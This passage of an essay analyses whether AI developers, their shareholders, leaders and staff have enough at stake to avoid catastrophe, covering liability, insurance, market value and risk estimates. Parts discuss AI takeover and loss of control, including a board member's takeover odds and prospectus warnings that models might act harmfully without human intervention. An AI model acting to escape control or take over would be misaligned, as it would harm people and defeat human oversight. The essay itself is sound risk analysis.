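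Punitive damages for near misses would also give companies a strong reason to hide them, because a company might expect to lose $1 trillion over one. The administration has already faced a mild form of this problem. In November, its task force advised agencies to limit regulatory penalties for companies that report serious incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent. GovAI notes that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves and the breached companies, not because reporting laws worked well. California officials said that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

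## How much a company and its shareholders can lose

Whatever liability rules Congress and the courts adopt, a developer can pay victims only with money it has or can raise. Anthropic and OpenAI are each worth more than $1 trillion, but most of that value comes from investors' expectations of future profits. A catastrophe could wipe it out long before a trial, so shareholders can lose much more than victims can collect.

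### What developers own and owe

Anthropic had $146.6 billion available on September 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That includes a credit line, which lenders might try to withdraw if the company faced ruinous lawsuits. The first version of Anthropic's prospectus, the document it had to publish before selling shares to the public, listed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The Associated Press put the November share sale at about $81 billion, so Anthropic probably holds around $200 billion now.

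Anthropic has promised to spend far more than that. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing. About $121.3 billion of this would go to Google's cloud business. Tully counted $630 billion in contracts in the first version of the prospectus, of which 70 percent was non-cancellable. Anthropic therefore owes about $441 billion whether or not it uses the computers.

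The company also reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but it didn't spend that money. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accountants count that increase as a cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the notes already converted in practice. Conversion would help victims, because lenders compete with them for a bankrupt company's money, while shareholders get only what is left.

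OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In July, it had more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centers. That month it told investors to expect $856 billion in computing costs and a cash burn of $278 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Cash burn is the amount by which spending exceeds income, so OpenAI will need investors to keep putting in money. They have been eager to do so. In February, *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a value of $730 billion before the new money. Investors added hundreds of billions of dollars to the company's value in nine months, but after a disaster it could lose that value faster.

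Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that make most of their money from advertising. At the end of 2024, Alphabet, which owns Google, had assets worth about $325 billion more than its debts, and Meta had about $183 billion more. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in profit that year and Meta about $62 billion. If one of their models caused a disaster, people would probably go on using Google Search and Instagram, and the companies could pay victims out of their profits for years. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable business outside AI.

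### What victims could collect

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, but that isn't all cash. A catastrophe might destroy the part that comes from its models, reputation and researchers. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Trout points out that AI researchers have used this freedom to great effect. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

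Victims can collect much of a company's market value even if it runs out of cash, as long as the business stays valuable. The company can sell new shares to pay them, or a bankruptcy court can approve a plan that gives them the company. After the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, a trust for its victims ended up owning most of the stock. But if the business collapses, victims share the remaining cash with everyone else the company owes.

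The table shows what they could collect from Anthropic in each case. It assumes that a collapse would leave only $200 billion in cash, and that suppliers would claim the full $441 billion under their contracts.

| Court award | Victims collect if the business keeps its value | Victims collect if it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 billion (100%) | $9 billion (43%) |
| $500 billion | $500 billion (100%) | $106 billion (21%) |
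| $5 trillion | $1.75 trillion (35%) | $184 billion (4%) |

Suppliers would probably claim less than this, since they could rent the computers to others. Even if suppliers claimed nothing, victims could collect no more than $200 billion after a collapse. They might also have to wait years for a verdict while the company kept spending its cash on computing.

Anthropic's shareholders would lose $1.75 trillion if the company collapsed, whatever the size of the damages award. If a $20 billion accident drove away Anthropic's customers for good, its shareholders would lose 87 times as much as the victims. Much of that business would go to rivals, so that part of the shareholders' loss would not be a loss to society. For accidents of this size, a developer's shareholders can have more to lose than everybody else combined, which supports Barnett's point about equity. In the $5 trillion attack, everybody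 else would lose more than the shareholders.

### What Anthropic told investors about catastrophe

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said that models might act harmfully on a large scale without human intervention, and that people might use them to attack infrastructure. It also told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, and that Anthropic's own policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

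A disaster at another company could hurt Anthropic too. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Each developer therefore has a financial reason to want its rivals to be safe, and its own caution protects only part of its value because another company's mistake could destroy the rest.

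Risk warnings are weak evidence of what a company believes. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because shareholders can sue over one they left out. Anthropic used 93 of its 335 pages for risks, while SpaceX, which sold shares earlier in 2026, used 38 of more than 250. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of its models as an ordinary problem. The statement about insurers is easier to check.

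### How much insurers could add

Developers already carry several kinds of insurance. One covers professional mistakes, such as when an AI agent puts a bug into a client's software. General liability insurance covers injuries and damage to property, and some cyber policies might pay if a model created a security hole. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect such policies to cover most of the harm AI has caused so far, including false answers and copyright violations.

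Existing insurance policies would cover very little of the $5 trillion attack. Trout considers it almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and an attack on power grids and payment systems would fall under at least one of these exclusions. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If a company with a $5 million limit per claim loses the data of 100,000 customers, and they file 50 lawsuits, the insurer still pays only $5 million.

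Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the full $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The attack would cost more than 3,000 times as much as that settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without limit.

Anthropic is probably right that the whole insurance industry could not cover the attack. American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which is what they own beyond what they owe. The attack would cost 4.5 times that, and insurers also need the surplus for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Trout estimates that they have promised to cover up to $30–45 trillion in all, which is safe only as long as most policyholders don't claim at once.

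Insurers are also becoming less willing to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, has prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* compares the market with cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature. Even then, cyber insurers had no good way to verify how secure their customers were, so they could charge for the risk but did little to reduce it. A developer without cover bears more of its own losses, which should make it more careful, but it also has no insurer inspecting it.

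### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

Trout asks whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion. He chose this sum because it is about the most that insurers would cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies combine several of them.

Using figures from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but most of the startups probably couldn't. Mistral, for example, was worth about $6 billion and had annual revenue of around $30 million. Trout thought Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might survive by raising more money. He was unsure about OpenAI, whose investors might invest more or rush to sell.

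Anthropic would pass the test today. The bill would use less than 14 percent of the $146.6 billion it had available in September, and the company is worth 29 times what it was in Trout's figures. OpenAI would probably pass too, though the bill would take its whole latest funding round, even if that round reaches the $20 billion Deutscher considers possible. The smaller startups would still have trouble, which will matter more if they learn to build equally dangerous models.

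Limited liability would normally prevent victims from making Elon Musk pay for harm caused by xAI, even though Trout considered the company safer than other startups partly because Musk, the world's richest man, backed it.

The results surprised Trout, who had earlier treated developers' inability to pay as the industry's main problem. He now thinks competition for customers and founders' overconfidence distort developers' decisions at least as much. He doubts that Altman or Musk would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. He also objects that the standard model includes a company's current assets but not its future profits.

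Measuring a company's possible loss by its market value instead of its current assets answers the objection about profits, because the share price is investors' estimate of what those profits are worth. His doubt about Altman and Musk is harder to answer, because it concerns what leaders want. His test also covers only catastrophes small enough to insure.

### Shareholders who also own the rest of the economy

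Limited liability caps what shareholders can lose on Anthropic, but many also own shares in other companies that a catastrophe would damage. Someone saving for retirement through an index fund may own a small part of nearly every large company in the world. Suppose all listed shares are worth $150 trillion, and the $5 trillion attack wipes out Anthropic and cuts the value of all other listed shares by 2 percent. Shareholders would lose $1.75 trillion on Anthropic and about $3 trillion on the other companies.

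Owning the whole market also changes how an investor sees competition between AI companies. Suppose Anthropic could gain $300 billion in market value, all of it taken from rivals, by skipping some safety tests, but doing so created a 1 percent chance of causing the attack. People who own only Anthropic would gain $300 billion, against an expected loss of about $20 billion. Investors who own the whole market should want Anthropic to run the tests, because their other AI shares would fall by as much as Anthropic rose, leaving them with no gain and an expected loss of about $50 billion.

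Index funds have little say in how AI companies are run. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special share. The founders of Alphabet and Meta also hold most of the votes in their companies. Founders usually have most of their wealth in one company, so they gain when it overtakes a rival. Even if index funds had control, they would consider only damage to share prices, and a disaster that killed a million poor people might barely affect those prices.

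Some large investors have another reason to favor speed. In February, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI and Amazon invested $50 billion. Both sell OpenAI computing power, so they earn money from those sales as it expands, even if its shares eventually become worthless.

### Can share prices reflect extinction?

A company's leaders could use its share price to gauge the risk of catastrophes that the stock market would survive, but the price is much less useful for gauging the risk of extinction. Suppose a trader believes that investors are ignoring a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. She could borrow Anthropic shares, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. But she can't collect if everyone dies, and the price may never fall if everyone survives. She makes money only if other investors become frightened before the disaster, so she has little reason to make the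 trades that would correct the price.

Even if Anthropic's share price accurately reflected the risk of extinction, it would do little to deter the company. If a new model added one percentage point to that risk, Anthropic's shares should lose 1 percent of their value, or $17.5 billion. The expected loss to the world, at $10 million per life, would be $820 trillion. If investors also expected the model to add $50 billion to the company's value, the share price would rise when Anthropic released it. The shares of every other company should also fall by 1 percent, so Anthropic's leaders would still appear to be outperforming the market.

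The risk should show up more clearly in interest rates. People who expect the world to end soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. An annual extinction risk of 1 percent should add about one percentage point to interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) to argue that low interest rates showed markets weren't expecting transformative AI soon. But people who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so high rates alone wouldn't show which outcome people expect. Higher rates would also apply to the whole economy, so they wouldn't specifically penalize the company that creates the risk.

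### Evidence from oil and pollution

Other industries offer better evidence of how companies behave when they can't pay for the harm they do. Judson Boomhower studied Texas oil and gas producers in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). Small producers could pollute groundwater or abandon their wells and then go bankrupt, leaving the state to clean up. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring them to have a bond, a form of insurance that pays the state if the producer doesn't. The requirement took effect at different times for different producers, in an order that had little to do with their behavior, so Boomhower could compare producers that already needed a bond with those that didn't yet.

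About 6 percent of producers left the industry almost at once. They were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Among the producers that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average, and environmental problems became much less common. The largest 20 percent, which produced most of the oil, hardly changed, presumably because they already had enough money to be worth suing.

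Anthropic and Alphabet resemble the large producers if a catastrophe could cost $20 billion, so requiring them to insure against it would probably change little. If it could cost $5 trillion, every developer resembles the small producers. But the bond worked in Texas because insurers could provide it, and they can't provide one for trillions of dollars.

A parent company is a shareholder in its subsidiary, so it doesn't normally have to pay the subsidiary's debts. Until 1998, courts in some parts of the United States were more willing than those in others to make parents pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. That year, the Supreme Court gave parents stronger protection nationwide. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with those whose parents already had it.

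Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent more at the subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. These subsidiaries don't seem to have produced more goods, but they invested less in pollution-control equipment. A company like Alphabet might similarly become less careful if it could keep its AI liabilities in a subsidiary with little money. The increase in emissions was modest, though, so liability was clearly not the only thing keeping them down. Both studies also concern damage that happens regularly and that inspectors can measure, so they don't show how companies treat a danger that hasn't yet materialized.

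BP's experience shows that a company may pay far more than a legal cap suggests. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. A federal law capped BP's liability for damages at $75 million, not counting cleanup costs, unless it had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and after a meeting at the White House that June, it agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. A judge later found BP grossly negligent, so the cap would not have applied anyway.

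In 2016, BP put its total cost at $61.6 billion, about 800 times the cap, although this included cleanup costs and fines that the cap did not cover. Its shares lost about half their value in the ten weeks after the explosion. BP was rich enough to pay, and it wanted to keep drilling in American waters. Anthropic and OpenAI would be under similar pressure to pay after a $60 billion disaster, since they need permission to build data centers and want to sell to governments.

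Taxpayers bore part of even that bill, because companies can usually deduct damages from their taxable profits. BP's cost after tax was $44 billion, more than a quarter below its cost before tax. At the American federal rate of 21 percent, $100 billion in deductible damages would cost a profitable developer $79 billion.

### Would the government step in?

Developers may also expect the government to rescue them, and people who expect a rescue take less care. Economists call this charity hazard. Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments add up to about $1.6 trillion. If either company failed, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers could lose contracts they are counting on, and the government might step in to prevent a wider crash.

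In 2025, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to become the "insurer of last resort" for AI. Soon afterward, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for chips, then withdrew the remark. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He said his earlier comment to Cowen was about catastrophes that only a government could deal with, such as criminals using AI to disrupt critical infrastructure. Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

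Altman's explanation fairly describes who would pay for the $5 trillion attack. The government would have to restore the power and support the victims whether or not it rescued the company. That spending wouldn't reduce the shareholders' losses, so it shouldn't make them less careful. A bailout of the company would make them less careful, but only to the extent that it let them keep their shares. When the US government rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, it took almost 80 percent of the company, while AIG's trading partners got their money in full.

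If Anthropic's shareholders thought there was a 30 percent chance of a rescue that let them keep half of their $1.75 trillion, their expected loss from a ruinous catastrophe would fall by 15 percent, to about $1.5 trillion. Suppliers and lenders would gain more than shareholders from a rescue like AIG's. If they expected one, they would have less reason to ask how safe a developer's models were before financing its next data center.

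## What leaders and staff stand to lose, and what they believe

A developer's shareholders can lose only their investment, but its leaders and staff could also lose their careers or their lives. Many of them say so in public. Whether this makes them careful depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is, and on what they expect to gain if one doesn't happen.

### What leaders have said about the risk

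The table gives the best-known statements by people who run or oversee frontier developers.

| Leader | Date | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | "maybe 10% or 20%" | AI "will go wrong" |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | "between 10% and 25%" | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
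| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | None given | "lights-out for all of us" |
| Sam Altman | July 2026 | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By 2025 | 10% to 20% | AI destroys humanity |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | "definitely non-zero" | AI causes a catastrophe for humanity |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | "actually pretty high" | The "underlying risk" that AI destroys humanity |
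| Paul Christiano, OpenAI board | November 2026 | "maybe 20 percent" | Within a year, AI leaves people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally |

Amodei gave his first figure to Fortune (2023) and widened the range in a podcast interview that October. In 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Nolan still gave Amodei's estimate as 10 to 25 percent in October 2026, but Amodei has sounded more worried about the speed of AI development this year. In January, Amodei (2026) warned against "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology* and said he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. By September, he was telling CBS News "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

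Altman's "lights-out" remark described the worst case, and he gave no probability for it. *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) reports that he called the good case "unbelievably good" on the same occasion. When a reporter asked him in July 2026 for the odds that AI wipes out humanity, he wouldn't give even a range (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). Six weeks later, he told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to stop (*Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, 2026). But unless a "very low" risk means zero risk, building the technology is a gamble, so he must accept some level of risk that he hasn't stated.

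Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had no number for the risk because a number would imply too much precision. In August 2026, Lila Ibrahim, another Google DeepMind executive, told Fortune (2026) that the odds of extinction are "not zero." In Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025), Pichai argues that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe.

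Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports him saying that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover. Altman, who also helps govern OpenAI, thinks the danger is very low, while Christiano thinks it could upend most people's lives within a year.

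Some of this disagreement arises because they have different events in mind. A future that goes "really, really badly" might be a dictatorship in which Amodei is still alive, and Christiano's 20 percent includes outcomes that some people survive. The estimates also cover AI from every developer, so Amodei's 25 percent isn't his estimate of the risk Anthropic creates. He may well believe that Anthropic reduces the total risk.

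### What staff believe

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Other researchers gave their own estimates over the next few weeks.

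| Who | Date | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity within ten years |
| Typical machine learning researcher | 2022 | 5% | Extinction or a similarly severe outcome |
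| Typical machine learning researcher | 2022 | 10% | The same, through loss of control over AI |

Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Turner's figure comes from EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). In a post that the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes and criticizes, Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future systems able to improve themselves. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that most headlines dropped this caveat.

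The 2022 figures come from an AI Impacts survey cited in *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026). Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The researchers' answers evidently depended on how the question was worded, and a 10 percent estimate from Hubinger or Amodei is probably no more exact. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) explains that inside a developer, "10 percent" can be shorthand for being very unsure about something that has never happened.

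The survey covered the whole field, not just the staff of frontier developers. The researchers who post estimates online aren't a random sample of their colleagues, because someone who thinks the risk is close to zero has little reason to join a viral argument about extinction, and Anthropic attracts people who worry about it. The broadest evidence is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. People can sign such a letter for many reasons, but it shows that concern extends well beyond a few dissidents.

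Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, gives a different impression of top executives. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, some wanted training to stop, and several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the danger was. They feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Marks and these employees could both be right if senior researchers are more worried than the executives they report to. In that case, the executives, who have the most power to stop, would also be less afraid for their own lives than the researchers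 are.

Marketing may explain some of what executives said about doom in earlier years, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Skeptics suspect it explains all such talk, but it is a poor explanation for Hubinger's post. A bank preparing to sell a company's shares would not want the company's head of alignment to announce that he has no plan. Resigning also costs money. According to *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026), Coxon gave up stock options shortly before the share sale. He had been at Anthropic for only a few months, so he probably had fewer to lose than long-serving colleagues.

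### One leader's calculation

A leader who believes AI has a 10 percent chance of killing them and keeps building it isn't necessarily irrational or insincere. Suppose a leader in their mid-forties would otherwise live another 40 years, and thinks building advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone soon. That risk shortens their life by an average of 4 years. To make up for it, success, which has a 90 percent chance, must be worth at least as much to them as 4.4 more years of life, or one-ninth of the 40. At Amodei's upper figure of 25 percent, if all of it meant death, success would have to be worth about 13 years, or a third of the 40.

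The value of more money to a leader depends on how much a rich person still wants it. A leader with $1 billion could spend $40 million a year, a thousand times what the average American consumes. Under log utility, the least cautious of Jones's assumptions, spending ten times as much would be worth 7.1 extra years of life at $40 million a year. With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited money would be worth only about two extra days.

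| What success brings the leader | Worth in years of life | Enough to accept a 10% risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much spending, under log utility | 7.1 | Yes |
| Unlimited spending, at a risk aversion of 2 | 0.006 | No |
| A one-in-four chance of 20 more years of life | 5 | Yes |
| Power and a place in history | No market price | Only if the leader would give up 4.4 years for them |

Power and fame are the hardest to value, and they may matter most to people who already have all the money they can use. Some leaders seem willing to trade years of life for a part in the history of AI. After releasing a new model in July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen." Someone who feels that way would consider missing the arrival of advanced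 AI a loss in itself.

The hope of a longer life is also a powerful motive, and it isn't always selfish. Amodei said in a 2025 interview that his father's death drives his urgency about AI's benefits (Fortune, 2025). But if AI will eventually extend life, a leader who wants only to live longer should usually wait. For example, a leader might have 40 years left to live, AI might add 20 more, and waiting five years might cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent. Launching now would give the leader a 90 percent chance of living another 60 years, an average of 54 years. Waiting would give an average of about 56, even with a 2 percent chance of dying from something else before the launch. A leader who launches now under those conditions must want something that can't wait, or must expect a rival to launch first.

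Leaders have much less to lose by building if they expect rivals to create most of the risk anyway. If competitors would create a 9 percent risk and the leader's company would raise it to 10, only the added percentage point counts in the leader's decision. That point takes 0.4 years off the leader's life expectancy, so success has to be worth only about five months of life to justify going ahead, and a leader with almost any ambition would value it that highly. Marks gives commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as the reasons that companies keep building. According to Coxon, staff at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to be as responsible.

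The two explanations differ on what would make a leader stop. A leader who thinks the benefits justify a 10 percent risk would keep building even without competitors, while one who is only trying to stay ahead of a less careful rival should be willing to stop if the rival does. A leader who wants a place in history has a reason to beat even an equally safe rival, but one who wants a longer life does not, because the rival's medicines would work just as well.

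Altman's decision is easier to explain if his "very low" means 1 percent. Even if he had no rivals, success would have to be worth only about five months of his life to him. A 1 percent risk would also mean an expected 82 million deaths.

### An employee's calculation

An engineer has much less influence over the outcome than a chief executive does. Suppose an engineer would forfeit $5 million in shares by quitting, and that their departure would slow the company enough to cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. If they value their own life at $10 million, that reduction in risk is worth $10 to them personally, far less than the $5 million they would give up.

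Quitting would also save an expected 8,200 other people's lives. The engineer should therefore quit if they would pay about $610 to save a stranger's life, as many people would. But the one-in-a-million figure is an assumption that nobody could check. The company might replace the engineer within a month. If the engineer works on safety, leaving could make things worse, and many who stay give this as their reason.

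If all 1,300 people who signed the July letter resigned and their effects added up, the risk of extinction would fall by 0.13 percentage points. That would be worth $13,000 to each of them, still far less than the $5 million an engineer would give up by resigning. A mass resignation would probably reduce the risk by more than that, because a company that lost its best researchers might have to stop training for months. Even so, it would have to cut the risk by 50 percentage points before an engineer who cared only about their own life would prefer to join in. Signing a letter requires almost no sacrifice by comparison, and far more people have signed than have resigned.

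Some people do leave. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril." A resignation like his or Coxon's may matter more for the attention it gets than for the work the company loses. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with them and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Coxon may have influenced the risk more by leaving publicly than he could have by staying, but few people who left after him would get as much attention.

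An employee's shares are also a weak reason to be careful at work. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins the company, an engineer with $5 million of shares has an expected loss of $50,000. Delaying the model to make it safer would protect that $50,000, but it might cost the engineer more in lost growth. An employee who can sell the shares before a disaster can avoid the loss altogether.

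### Do personal stakes make people careful?

The 2008 financial crisis is a good test of whether a large personal stake makes a leader careful, because many bank chief executives had much of their own money in their banks. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied 95 American banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) and found that, before the crisis, chief executives typically held shares and options worth more than eight times their annual pay. If these stakes made them careful, the banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have fared best.

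Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that banks did better in the 2008 financial crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. The executives didn't sell their shares ahead of the crash, and they lost about $30 million each on average. Most of them seem not to have seen it coming, and a large potential loss can't restrain people who think it won't happen.

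In *The Wages of Failure* (2010), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann dispute the idea that the 2008 financial crisis ruined the people responsible. They examined Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed that year. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman took out about $1 billion, considerably more than their shares had been worth at the start of the period. The shares they still held in 2008 lost almost all their value, but the executives came out well ahead over the whole period.

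The two studies are compatible, since one measures the shares executives still held and the other adds up what they had already taken out. Together they suggest that an executive can lose a great deal in a crash and still have gained from the years of risk-taking before it. The value of a leader's shares on the day before a disaster can therefore exaggerate how much the leader has to fear. The totals don't prove that the executives took risks because they could cash out.

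AI leaders can sell shares too, now that investors are eager to buy. A founder who has sold $1 billion of shares can live on $40 million a year whatever happens to the company. If a disaster later wipes out another $30 billion in shares, the founder loses influence and the ability to give money away, but can still live just as comfortably. The threat of losing equity is therefore a weaker deterrent than its size suggests when a catastrophe would leave markets working.

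Personal stakes seem to make people more careful when they can't escape them. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England bankers of the 1860s and 1870s, who could be personally liable for some of their banks' losses. New laws protected property that belonged to the bankers' wives, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect, so two otherwise similar bankers could have very different amounts at stake. Banks run by men with the new protection borrowed more heavily and lost more in the depression that began in 1873. Unlike these bankers, who could recognize a bad loan, AI leaders have never seen the catastrophe they would need to avoid.

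Sharing the danger gives a leader a reason to be careful, as Barnett argues, but even the threat of death doesn't always overcome a leader's confidence. Stockton Rush, the head of the submersible company OceanGate, trusted his own judgment even though experts in the industry warned him in 2018 that his experimental approach could end in catastrophe. In June 2023, he was piloting the company's vessel Titan on a dive to the *Titanic* when it imploded, killing him and the four others aboard.

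### Concern for other people

Leaders may also hold back because they don't want other people to die, and even very slight concern could be enough. In the earlier example, everyone gained 1 unit if AI succeeded and lost 4 if it killed them, and an extra private gain raised the risk a leader would accept from 20 to 50 percent. If the leader cared about each stranger only one-millionth as much as about themselves, that limit would fall back to almost exactly 20 percent, because the gains and losses of 8.2 billion others would far outweigh the leader's own. Even at one ten-billionth, the limit would fall to about 40 percent.

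People's concern doesn't usually grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average, they offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If a leader feels the death of humanity as something like the death of a hundred people, rather than of 8.2 billion, concern for others restrains them far less. Grace's project leader, who values humanity's future less than ten times as much as a career, is an example.

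Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, Fortune reported in October 2026. A founder with 2 percent of the company, worth $35 billion after the first day of trading, would give away $28 billion and keep $7 billion. The pledge reduces by the same proportion what founders personally gain if the company succeeds and what they lose if it fails. It may make little difference to how they weigh one against the other, but it makes both smaller compared with losing their own life. The pledge doesn't reduce the founders' power, because they can give the shares away without giving up control.

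The pledge could also give an altruistic founder a new reason to hurry, since a more valuable company means more money for good causes. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. If that price held, $28 billion would save 5.6 million people, or about 0.07 percent of the world's population. A founder who valued all lives equally should therefore refuse to add even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction to earn the money. Donations can't justify the risks that Amodei and Hubinger describe. To justify them, the founders would need to expect much larger benefits from the technology itself, or to believe that humanity is safer with Anthropic in the race.

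### Altruists who might accept extinction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warns in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that many people at AI companies lean toward total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the sum of well-being across all sentient beings, with no special weight for humans. If AI systems turn out to be sentient, can be happier than people and need fewer resources, the theory could favor giving them the resources, even if humanity died out as a result.

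Hendrycks cites Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* as evidence that some people do hold this view. They argue that total well-being would eventually be much greater in a world populated by digital minds that get exceptional benefit from resources. They also describe a compromise in which these minds receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep the rest. Hendrycks thinks the compromise shows utilitarians' priorities, and that they would choose the AIs over humans if they couldn't have both.

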